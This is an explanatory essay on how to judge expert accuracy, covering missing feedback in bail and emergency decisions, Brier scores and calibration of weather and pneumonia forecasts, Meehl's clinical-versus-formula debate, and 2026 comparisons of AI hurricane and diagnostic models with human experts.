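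Such an experiment would be even harder to justify in bail decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. The decision depends largely on predicting whether the defendant would, for example, miss a court date or commit another crime if released. The court eventually learns what released defendants did, but nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released.

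Judges may learn from the newspaper that someone they released was dangerous, but they get no sign of their mistake when they jail someone harmless. Researchers who want to know whether an algorithm would choose better than judges have the same gap in their data. They can't score the algorithm on defendants it would release but the judges jailed.

In 2018, a team of economists and computer scientists published a comparison of New York City's judges with an algorithm. They used differences in the judges' leniency to get around this problem. As an example with invented numbers, suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and nine of the 90 fail to appear. Strict judges release 80 of every 100, and seven of the 80 fail to appear.

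The researchers rank the 90 defendants released by the lenient judges by the algorithm's estimate of risk, then pretend to jail the ten riskiest. This leaves 80 people, the same number that the strict judges released, and the researchers know whether each of them appeared in court. Jailing ten of the 90 at random would leave about eight who failed to appear. The strict judges got this down to seven, so they chose the additional ten only slightly better than chance. If the algorithm leaves five, it has chosen them much better than the strict judges did.

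The equal release rates matter because a judge can reduce missed court dates simply by jailing more people. A lower rate of missed court dates among released defendants is evidence of better prediction only when the judges being compared release the same share of defendants.

The comparison still depends on three assumptions. Lenient and strict judges must see similar defendants, which is plausible if the court assigns cases more or less by chance, but not if strict judges get the serious ones. Lenient judges must also be no better than strict ones at using signs missing from the data, such as a defendant's behavior in the courtroom. The algorithm starts from the people the lenient judges released, so any such skill would make the algorithm look better than it is. Finally, a defendant must behave the same way whichever judge orders the release, which may not hold if judges set different release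 conditions.

Even if all of this holds, the method can only test decisions stricter than those of the lenient judges. It provides no information about the ten defendants in every hundred whom those judges jailed. It also doesn't establish that judges should care only about missed court dates. A judge who jails someone likely to appear in court but also likely to hurt a witness may have a different aim, and would look like a poor predictor if the comparison counted only appearances.

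### Auditing an emergency physician's feedback

Commoncog reproduces a set of questions from Hogarth's *Educating Intuition* that people can ask about their own intuitions. They cover how often the person has made the judgment, how clear and immediate the feedback was, whether anything compromised it, and how much luck was involved. An auditor can also use them to examine someone else's job by adding questions about missing and censored cases.

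Hogarth's standard example of a wicked learning environment is the hospital emergency room. Take a physician there who decides whether patients with chest pain can safely go home, where "safely" means without a heart attack in the next 30 days:

1. How many of these judgments has the physician made, and for how many did the outcome come back? There may be thousands of judgments but very few known outcomes. Patients with minor complaints go on to their own doctors, and those with serious ones go to another ward.
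2. Which outcomes are missing? The physician hears mainly about patients who return to the same emergency room. Those who recover, go to a different hospital or die at home mostly vanish. If the physician admits a patient, nobody learns whether that patient would have been fine at home.
3. How soon does the outcome arrive? The physician sees what happens during the shift, while the judgment covers 30 days.
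4. Would two people agree on whether the judgment was right? They would usually agree about a confirmed heart attack. They might not if a patient came back with vague pain after failing to take the prescribed medicine.
5. Does the record stop at some limit? If the hospital tracks only patients who return within three days, a heart attack on the fifth day looks like a success.
6. Did anyone's actions change the outcome? Another doctor may have treated the patient in the meantime. Treatment can also hide errors, since antibiotics, for example, will cure many infections that a physician has misidentified.
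7. Could luck account for the record? Most patients with chest pain are not about to have a heart attack, so even a careless physician may go months without a known disaster.

Given these answers, long experience of sending people home is weak evidence that the physician does it well. The physician may still do it well, because physicians don't learn only from their own patients. Larrick and Feiler stress that they also learn collectively. Medical schools teach the results of thousands of studies, and a study that follows every patient for 30 days can supply what a single physician's experience leaves out. Collective learning can also fail, as it did when doctors agreed for centuries that bloodletting worked.

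The hospital could send each physician a monthly list of their patients' outcomes, though this feedback may not make the physician's judgments more accurate. The list would be useful immediately for checking past decisions. Even if the physician has never seen the outcomes, they may be recorded in insurance claims, death registers and other hospitals' files. Someone can match those records to the physician's decisions to find out how the patients sent home fared.

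## Scoring probability judgments: weather forecasters and physicians

A hospital can score a physician's past judgments by comparing them with what happened to the patients. Counting right and wrong answers is misleading when one answer is nearly always right. If 5% of patients with a cough have pneumonia, a physician who tells every one of them that they don't have it will be right 95% of the time. Counting this way also leaves out whether the physician was nearly certain or only leaning slightly toward an answer. If the physician states a probability, the hospital can score that confidence too.

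Scoring probability judgments requires many forecasts, because a single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong unless the judge said 0% or 100%. If it rains on a day with a 10% forecast, the forecast wasn't a mistake as long as it rains on about one in ten such days.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 60 days and a 70% chance on another 40. If it rains on 6 of the first 60 days (10%) and 28 of the other 40 (70%), she is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as her probabilities imply.

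Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. It rained on 34 of the 100 days. A second forecaster, who knows only that about 34% of days at this time of year are wet, forecasts a 34% chance of rain every day. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts can't help anyone choose a day to paint a fence because they are the same every day.

The second forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to days that turn out wet than to days that stay dry, because he gave the same probability every day. The first forecaster said 70% before 28 of the 34 wet days (82%) but only 12 of the 66 dry ones (18%).

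A judge can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. A third forecaster might sort the days exactly as the first one does, but say 50% where the first says 10%, and 100% where the first says 70%. Someone who had studied her record could convert her numbers back without losing any information, but someone who took them at face value would overestimate the chance of rain.

### The Brier score

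The Brier score, which dates from 1950, puts calibration and discrimination into one number. Write 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, subtract that from the forecast probability, square the difference, and average over all the days. Zero is a perfect score, and 1 is the worst possible. For the first forecaster:

| Forecast | Outcome | Days | Score per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Dry | 54 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
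| 10% | Rain | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 70% | Dry | 12 | 0.49 | 5.88 |
| 70% | Rain | 28 | 0.09 | 2.52 |

The total is 13.8, and dividing by 100 days gives 0.138. Whether that is good depends on how hard the days were to forecast, which is why meteorologists split the score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

- Uncertainty is the base rate times its complement, here 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244. It belongs to the weather, and the forecaster can do nothing about it. It is greatest when rain and no rain are equally common.
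- Resolution measures how far the days in each forecast group differ from the average day. Here it is 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.34)² + 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.34)² = 0.0864. It is closely related to discrimination, and higher is better.
- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Despite the name, it is a penalty, so lower is better. For the first forecaster it is zero.

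This gives 0.2244 − 0.0864 + 0 = 0.138, as before. The three forecasters compare as follows:

| Forecaster says | Resolution | Reliability penalty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 70% | 0.0864 | 0 | 0.138 |
| Always 34% | 0 | 0 | 0.224 |
| 50% or 100% | 0.0864 | 0.132 | 0.270 |

The third forecaster scores worse than the man who knows only the base rate, even though she can tell wet days from dry ones and he can't. A judge with a poor Brier score may therefore still know something, so it helps to examine the score's components before dismissing anyone.

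Meteorologists use a skill score to compare judges who face different tasks. It is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the uncertainty, which gives 0.385 for the first forecaster, 0 for the second and −0.20 for the third. The adjustment matters most for rare events. If hail falls on 1% of days, someone who says 1% every day gets a Brier score of 0.0099, far better than the first forecaster's 0.138, but a skill score of 0.

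A forecaster also gets her best expected Brier score by stating the probability she actually believes. If she believes that the chance of rain is 70%, she can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and a worse score, 0.25, if she says 90%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

### The record on rain

American forecasters have been giving the public rain probabilities since the 1950s, and the National Weather Service began doing so nationwide in 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviews operational and experimental programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities from their own judgment, and concludes that they can do this reliably for both rain and temperature.

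*Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975), which reports an earlier experiment by the same pair, shows how narrow the skill can be. Fourteen forecasters in St. Louis produced 771 sets of forecasts over one winter. Their probabilities of rain at individual gauges were accurate and well calibrated. But when they forecast the same weather at the same time for the whole metropolitan area, giving the probability of rain at any of twenty gauges, their average probability was considerably lower than the actual frequency. The official forecast is for rain at a point, and the Weather Service generally checked it at a single official gauge, so the forecasters had much less practice with the area question.

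Many of the forecasters may also have been unsure which question they normally answered when they gave a probability of rain. Winkler and Murphy report that in a survey of almost 700 Weather Service forecasters, only 40% preferred the official definition, while 36% preferred to define it as the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

The largest test comes from Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*. They collected 12.8 million rain forecasts from the National Weather Service and two companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, for 734 American weather stations over two years ending in October 2010. That was before AI weather models, so the forecasters had only conventional computer guidance. The skill scores for October to March were:

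| Days ahead | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.329 | 0.269 | 0.345 |
| 6 | – | 0.117 | 0.154 |
| 7 | – | 0.056 | −0.099 |
| 9 | – | −0.080 | −0.171 |

CustomWeather forecast rain over 24 hours and the other two over 12, so its column isn't strictly comparable with theirs.

Up to about six days ahead, resolution fell steadily with lead time while reliability hardly changed. Forecasters know less about rain several days away, but if they recognize this and move their probabilities closer to the base rate, as they should, they can stay calibrated. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, note that a 70% forecast should come true 70% of the time whether it is for the next hour or the next year.

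Beyond six or seven days, both companies' forecasts had negative skill scores. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because always giving the base rate would have scored zero. The companies were publishing confident probabilities without the information to justify them. For more than a fifth of the days that stayed dry, The Weather Channel had given a 60% chance of rain eight days ahead. It also avoided saying 50% because it believed the public would take that to mean "don't know", although 50% was more than twice the usual frequency of rain. CustomWeather's founder told the researchers that the company had been deriving its probabilities for later days from forecast rainfall totals, and that the method needed work.

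Human forecasters at The Weather Channel rarely adjusted forecasts more than six days ahead, so the failures at that range were mostly failures of automated guidance. Bickel and colleagues take the much better short-range record as a sign that the forecasters added considerable skill, but some of the difference must come from the shorter lead time.

Even the good forecasts were not perfectly calibrated. With this much data, small errors are easy to detect, and most of the Weather Service's probabilities failed a strict test, although its next-day forecasts of 10% and 90% passed in the warm season. When The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time. An error of that size might matter to an electricity company, though hardly to someone planning a picnic.

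Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, attribute weather forecasters' good calibration to plentiful information, detailed feedback and long practice at putting numbers on their uncertainty. Forecasts also don't affect the weather, so acting on them doesn't distort the feedback. But feedback doesn't help people who ignore it. Wright and colleagues cite a study of blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week but were no better calibrated than other people about how often certain hands come up.

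Stewart and colleagues (1997) found in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* that temperature and rain forecasts were highly accurate and that forecasters largely agreed with each other. Forecasters do less well with hail, as Kahneman and Klein pointed out. Hail is rare at any one place and tends to fall in narrow strips, sometimes where nobody is there to report it. A forecaster may therefore see few confirmed cases in a year and may count some correct warnings as false alarms.

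### The record on pneumonia

The standard contrast with weather forecasters comes from Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted in 2009). Physicians at an outpatient clinic estimated the probability that each of their patients had pneumonia, and chest X-rays then showed which patients had it. The physicians' estimates were much too high. Two popular accounts that appear to draw on this study give slightly different figures for the physicians' most confident estimates. According to Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage*, about 20% of patients had pneumonia when physicians were 88% confident of it. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* gives a frequency of about 15% for a stated 90%. The gap is about 68 points in the first account and 75 in the second, compared with 14 points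 for The Weather Channel.

Like the third forecaster in the example, the physicians gave probabilities that were wrong but contained real information. They were sensitive to how much the presence or absence of each symptom changed the odds, and they appeared to use the base rate correctly. A colleague who knew their record could have used their estimates to decide which patients to X-ray first.

A much larger European study seems at first to contradict this one. Fierce Healthcare's *X-ray enables docs to more accurately diagnose pneumonia* reports that doctors in 12 countries examined 2,810 patients with an acute cough and judged whether each had pneumonia. Every patient then had an X-ray, including those the doctors thought did not have pneumonia, so selective feedback could not distort the results. The doctors wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in only 31 patients. But 140 patients had it, and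 the lead researcher, Saskia van Vugt, said the first assessment missed most of them (Medical Xpress, 2013).

Physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia in one study and missed cases of it in the other. These results are compatible because the European doctors answered yes or no, and that answer depends both on how likely a doctor thinks pneumonia is and on how likely it must be before the doctor says yes. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia may reasonably answer no. If the true chance for such patients is 10%, the doctor overestimates the risk and still misses pneumonia in one in ten of them. The study shows that the doctors were cautious about diagnosing pneumonia, but it can't show whether their probability estimates were too high or too low.

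More recent evidence on probabilities comes from a survey that gave clinicians written cases. Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds* reports that most of them put the probability of disease too high in almost every case, both before and after a test result. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* gives the typical answers of attending physicians, who came closer to the evidence than residents or nurse practitioners did:

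| Situation | Physicians' estimate | Range from published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia after a positive X-ray | 95% | 46–65% |
| Pneumonia after a negative X-ray | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer after a positive mammogram | 50% | 3–9% |

The survey compared clinicians' answers about hypothetical patients with rates in the literature, not with the outcomes of their own patients. It is good evidence that clinicians misjudge what test results mean, but weaker evidence about how well they would judge a patient in person, when they could also consider the patient's appearance and breathing.

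Some of the miscalibration may come from the format in which people state their judgments. Wright and colleagues describe a forecasting task in which 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds, so an unfamiliar format can worsen calibration. Physicians rarely have to state a percentage, whereas weather forecasters do it daily. One alternative is to use past outcomes to fit a formula that converts a clinician's level of concern into a probability. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (2026) took roughly this approach and found clinical judgment no worse calibrated than five standard warning scores, though the calibration was mostly due to the fitted formula. The result suggests that clinicians' impressions can be converted into decent probabilities, but it doesn't show that clinicians could state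 such probabilities themselves.

### Overconfidence or caution

Physicians may have a good reason to overstate the probability of pneumonia. Missing a case can kill the patient, while an unnecessary X-ray costs little. A physician who says 88% may believe the probability is much lower but want to make sure that somebody acts.

The problem with this reply is that physicians can weigh the harm of each kind of error when deciding whether to treat, without changing the probability. Suppose that failing to treat a sick patient is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one. Treatment is then worthwhile whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so an honest estimate of 15% already justifies it. If a physician inflates a 5% chance to 15% because missing the disease is dangerous, and the hospital applies a 10% threshold for the same reason, they count the danger twice and will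 treat people they shouldn't.

Meteorologists also separate the probability estimate from the decision to act on it. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, score probability forecasts at the thresholds where different users would act, since a farmer and an airport may need to respond to different levels of risk. Physicians seem to have thresholds too. *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, which Christensen-Szalanski co-wrote, found that most physicians acted as though a patient had pneumonia once their estimate passed a threshold, but that the threshold varied widely among physicians. If a physician already considered the harm of missing a case when setting the threshold, there is less reason to inflate the estimate as well.

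The written cases are also some evidence against the reply, because the clinicians overestimated even though no patient could come to harm. But a habit of exaggerating risk might carry over to a questionnaire. A bias can also have a more mundane cause than fear or overconfidence. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim suspected the software. Forecasters there changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then picked the probability.

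A direct test would give physicians the files of past patients whose outcomes are known, ask only for probabilities, and pay them according to their Brier scores. Nobody's treatment would depend on the answers, and inflating them would cost the physicians money. If the estimates fell to realistic levels, caution would be the likely explanation for the earlier inflation. A second test would compare estimates for a dangerous disease with estimates for a harmless one that is equally common and equally hard to recognize. Caution should inflate only the estimates for the dangerous disease, while a general misunderstanding of probability should inflate both. Patients should discount an estimate of 88% under either explanation, but the remedies differ. Physicians who shade their estimates out of caution need to be asked a different question, while those who believe their estimates need feedback.

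### How many cases it takes

A good score over a few cases may be luck. Bickel and Kim use a standard formula to check calibration. If a forecaster says f on N occasions and is right about the probability, the observed frequency will fall within the following range 99% of the time:

f ± 2.576 × √(f × (1 − f) / N)

For the 40 days at 70% in the example, the range is 51% to 89%, or 21 to 35 days of rain. The forecaster's 28 rainy days match the forecast exactly, but someone whose "70%" days were really wet 60% of the time could easily have had the same result. An 80% chance of catching an error of that size, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 170 forecasts of 70%. Bickel and Kim assessed only the probabilities that The Weather Channel had used at least 40 times.

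Large errors show up much sooner. If a physician's estimate of 88% were accurate, the chance that at most one of five such patients had pneumonia would be less than one in a thousand, so five X-rays could be enough to cast serious doubt on the estimate.

Showing that a judge beats the base rate is a separate calculation. Take the difference between the two Brier scores on each case, and let d be its average and s its standard deviation. The number of cases needed, again for an 80% chance of success, is roughly:

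n = (2.8 × s / d)²

The first forecaster improves on the base rate by 0.0864 on average, but the daily difference varies widely (s is about 0.24) because she does worse than the base rate whenever it rains on a 10% day or stays dry on a 70% day. She needs about 60 days to demonstrate her skill. A weaker forecaster, also perfectly calibrated, says 30% on 60% of the days and 40% on the rest. Her average improvement is only 0.0024, with s about 0.047, so she needs about 3,000 days, or more than eight years of daily forecasts.

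Medical formulas can have this problem too. *Development and internal validation of a parsimonious model for neurological deterioration* (2026) tested a formula for predicting which patients would get worse after surgeons removed a clot from an artery in the brain. Its Brier score was 0.180, against 0.182 for always giving the base rate, a skill score of 0.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the skill score ran from −3.5% to 13.3%, so the formula may be worse than the base rate or moderately better.

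These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but they often aren't. One storm can bring rain to dozens of weather stations, so the 12.8 million forecasts amount to far fewer separate tests. The same is true of a physician's cases during a single flu outbreak. Selecting the best performers from a group also makes it easier to mistake luck for skill. An unskilled judge has about a one in 40 chance of appearing to beat the base rate at the 5% level, so if a hospital tests 20 unskilled judges, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The hospital will be tempted to promote whoever passes, but it should score that person again on new cases before relying on their judgment.

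## Comparing the expert with a formula

A hospital that has measured how accurately its physicians predict readmissions still doesn't know whether it needs physicians to make those predictions. A formula that adds up a few facts from the chart might predict readmissions just as well and cost much less. The hospital can find out by giving the physicians and the formula the same cases and comparing their accuracy.

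In a 1954 book that Kahneman read in the army, Paul Meehl asked whether clinical judgment or mechanical prediction is more accurate, and the comparison is still framed this way. Clinical judgment, in Meehl's sense, means combining information in one's head to make a prediction, in any profession. Mechanical prediction means combining it by a fixed rule, so that anyone who applies the rule to the same facts gets the same answer.

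Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl limited his comparison of experts and formulas to predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions. Meehl also distinguished the kind of information used from the way it is combined. A nurse's impression that a patient is withdrawn can go into a formula as a rating, and a psychologist can weigh test scores by intuition.

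The formula can be very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his type of offense and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were favorable. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists had also judged the men. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that they were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure.

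### Rules for a fair contest

The expert and the formula have to judge the same cases, because a judge who can skip the hard ones will look more accurate. In Burgess's study, the psychiatrists left a sizable fraction of the men undecided, while his count gave a prediction for every man.

The expert and the formula should also have the same information. If that isn't possible, the expert should have more, so that a lack of information can't explain why the expert did worse. In a 1943 study, college counselors predicted students' grades after seeing an aptitude test, the high school record, several other tests and an eight-page form, and then interviewing each student. The formula used only the aptitude test and the high school record. It did about as well as the counselors for women, and for men it explained 8% more of the variation in grades.

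Neither the expert nor the formula should influence how the outcome is measured. A 1941 study compared psychiatrists with a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. The psychiatrists made their predictions at staff meetings, and the therapy staff later met to rate the results, so the psychiatrists' expectations probably influenced the ratings and raised their score. Even so, across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%.

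Finally, the formula has to be tested on cases that were not used to fit it. Burgess's count hardly needed this precaution, because he chose his list of facts in advance and counted each fact once, so there were no weights to fit.

### The record since 1954

Meehl found about 20 comparisons for his book, and the formula at least matched the clinicians in nearly all of them. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies of health and human behavior. They counted one side as clearly ahead if its lead was at least roughly the size of 60% right against 50%. The formula was clearly ahead in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

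Grove and Meehl, who previewed these results with slightly different counts, had hoped to find areas in which clinicians excel, but the eight exceptions had no field or type of clinician in common. They attributed the exceptions to chance and to the additional information that the clinicians often had.

If the aim is to choose a method, the 65 ties favor the formula, which usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But if the aim is to find out whether clinicians have skill, a tie with a good formula is evidence that they do.

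A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, on predictions by mental health practitioners, had similar results. Recht reports that 52% of its 48 strictest comparisons favored the statistical method, 38% showed comparable performance and 10% favored the clinicians. Across these comparisons, the statistical methods were 13% more accurate.

For hiring and admissions, the figures come from Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They pooled 25 samples from 17 studies and calculated the average correlation between prediction and outcome:

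| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The formula's figures are somewhat generous because they assume that an organization keeps refining the weights as data accumulate. On a stricter estimate, for weights fitted to one sample and applied unchanged to the next, the formula no longer had an advantage on two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not predict either one better.

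In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did the formula have more. The common objection from clinicians that such studies deny them their usual information therefore fails as a criticism of the whole literature, but it can be a fair criticism of a particular study. A psychologist who normally spends an hour with each patient may do badly when a researcher gives her only eleven test scores, and the result would be weak evidence about her ordinary work. The researcher should repeat the comparison with her usual interview, and also give the formula her ratings from that interview. Kuncel and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it. If so, the best arrangement may be a clinician who rates what she sees and a formula that adds up the ratings.

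### A formula copied from the expert

In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested formulas derived from clinicians' own judgments. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged, from eleven scores on a personality test, whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's judgments, without using the true diagnoses, and then used it to classify the patients. The formula was usually more accurate than the psychologist whose judgments it was fitted to.

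The copy can be more accurate than the psychologist, even though it contains no knowledge that the psychologist lacks, because it applies the psychologist's average weights to every patient. The psychologist may give the same score more weight on Monday than on Tuesday, or more weight after seeing a very disturbed patient.

The lens model shows when the copy will be more accurate than the expert. The copy's accuracy is G·R_e, the judge's knowledge times the predictability of the outcome, with no loss for inconsistency. A copy of the admissions officer in the earlier example would score 0.54, against the officer's 0.43. But the version of the officer who also picked up something real that the weighted sum misses scored 0.67, and would be more accurate than the copy. Comparing the expert with the copy therefore tests whether the expert's departures from their own average weights are mostly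 noise or mostly insight.

For most judges, departures from a formula fitted to their own judgments are mostly noise, but they often reduce accuracy only slightly. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) compared judges with such formulas in 52 tasks, and the formulas did at least as well in about four-fifths of them. The formulas' average gain in correlation was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When four people forecast temperature and rain, their formulas gained nothing. Clinicians who estimated patients' IQs from inkblot tests beat their formulas by about 0.15, though students also beat theirs. Correcting a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar flaws raised the estimated gain considerably, so these figures may understate how much inconsistency reduces accuracy.

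In hiring, the gap between formula and expert in predicting job performance was 0.16. Inconsistency alone probably can't account for a gap that large. The experts must also have weighted the cues wrongly, and a formula that copied their judgments would have used the same weights.

### The broken leg

An expert's best reason to depart from a formula is a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Meehl himself gave the example of a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday. If we then learn that he broke his leg this week and is in a hip cast, we should no longer use the 84% estimate. Each such fact may be too rare to include in a formula, but there are many different ones, and together they could affect a good number of cases.

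Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians' departures from the formula must be wrong at least as often as right, because clinicians are not more accurate than the formula overall. The two are equally accurate in the cases where they agree, so if clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall.

This shows that clinicians gain nothing overall by departing from the formula, but some departures may still be good, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree about 20 yes-or-no cases. In four, the clinician has spotted a real broken leg and is right every time. In the other 16, the clinician has merely weighted the usual facts unevenly and is right in four. The clinician is right in 8 of the 20 and the formula in 12. A clinician who overrode the formula only for the broken legs would be right in 16.

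Forbidding this clinician to override the formula would lose four correct predictions, but allowing every override would lose eight. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians start from the formula and set a high threshold for overriding it. They note that the professor's case is so easy because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that a person in one stays home. A parole board that makes an exception for a prisoner because he seems to have found a purpose in life is not sure whether he has found one or how it would affect his behavior.

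In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether clear broken-leg overrides improve accuracy. A hospital could run one cheaply by having its physicians mark in advance whether each override rests on a special fact or a general impression, and later scoring the two groups separately.

### Does the scoring favor the formula?

Recht argues that Meehl's rules settle the contest almost by definition. Take all the patients whose charts contain the same recorded facts, and let q be the fraction who relapse. If someone gives each of them a probability p, the average Brier score for the group is:

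q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the reliability penalty from the weather example, and it is zero only when the forecast equals q. If 30% of these patients relapse, a clinician who says 20% for half of them and 40% for the rest, with no basis for the distinction, adds 0.01 to the score. As long as the future resembles the past, nobody using the same facts can score better than a formula that has learned q from past cases.

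But the argument applies only when the expert and the formula have the same facts. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula, so they could have predicted more accurately, but they rarely did.

Recht also objects that an average matters less to the person affected than the effect on that person. Grove and Meehl answer a version of this objection with the example of a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose a revolver with one bullet or a revolver with five. The prisoner should choose the one with a single bullet, even though there will be no second round to average over. Recht has a stronger argument when he says that a family doctor or a trial judge often considers benefits that nobody records. A formula can't be right or wrong about those benefits, and whoever designed the comparison may have chosen too narrow an outcome.

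### When formulas win, and when they go stale

Kahneman and Klein thought formulas clearly outperform people when cues are weak and predictability is low, and also when predictability is very high. In the second case, a rule is almost always right and people fail through occasional lapses of attention. Their example was the automatic trains at airports. Between these extremes, a practised expert with good feedback has a better chance of keeping up with a formula, as the temperature forecasters did with the formulas that copied their judgments.

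They also required conditions stable enough for the formula to stay valid. Recht thinks conditions in practice are often not that stable. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because accuracy decays. Medical risk scores, however, may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

Kuncel and colleagues consider the worry that formulas go out of date overblown for hiring. The main components of a manager's job have hardly changed in half a century, and a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy when the true weights drift, unless one changes sign. They argue that if a job did change suddenly, an expert's new weights would work better in a formula than when the expert applied them mentally. Grove and Meehl add that clinicians have the same problem, because they bring habits from where they trained to clinics with different patients.

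How long a formula stays accurate probably depends on the field. What makes a good manager may change slowly, but a hospital can change its tests and treatments within a few years. In either field, people can find out whether the formula still works by continuing to compare its predictions with outcomes. Grove and Meehl estimate that a clerk could check a formula in a new clinic by tallying hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

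### Hurricanes and hard diagnoses in 2026

Weather forecasters were the standard example of experts whom formulas could help but not replace. AI weather models, which appeared around 2022, have changed this. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls the 2025 hurricane season their coming of age. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a model whose three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

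Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares DeepMind's model with human experts at the US National Hurricane Center. Through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model predicted the paths of storms better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. The two predicted storm strength about equally well.

Forecasts are scored against the path each storm took and how strong its winds became. The center's own staff work these out from satellites, aircraft and instruments on the ground, so one side of the comparison helps set the standard it is judged by. This hardly matters for the path, because forecasts five days ahead often miss by far more than the uncertainty about where the storm was. It matters somewhat more for wind strength, which is harder to measure.

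The forecasters also had more information than the model, because they could consult its forecast before issuing their own. The center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. On storm paths, what the forecasters added or blended in made the result less accurate on average. The comparison covers only a few storms from part of one season, and forecasters may have reasons other than accuracy to avoid large jumps between one forecast and the next. Still, these experts get excellent feedback, and it was not enough to keep them ahead of the model.

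Microsoft published a medical study in *Science* in October 2026 that goes beyond the comparison Meehl had in mind. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes how the company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

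Answers to the journal cases were checked against the final diagnosis in the published report, which neither the doctors nor the system could influence. But the test includes only cases that somebody eventually diagnosed, so the results don't cover patients whose illness nobody identified. The journal cases are also ones a generalist would normally refer to a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the system's lead there was smaller but still very large.

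Meehl had left open-ended questions to clinicians, and naming a disease from all of medicine is much more open-ended than predicting whether a prisoner will break parole. Each side also chose its own questions and tests, so the system's lead may come from both gathering and combining information better. But a simulated patient can't look pale or hesitate before answering, and the physicians might have gained more than the system from seeing a real one.

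### Formulas built without outcomes

All of these comparisons required recorded outcomes to score the expert and the formula, and most of the formulas also required them to set the weights. A firm that never recorded how its employees turned out can't fit a formula to predict performance. It can use Goldberg's method and fit a formula to its recruiter's judgments instead, but that formula will repeat the recruiter's mistakes more consistently than the recruiter does.

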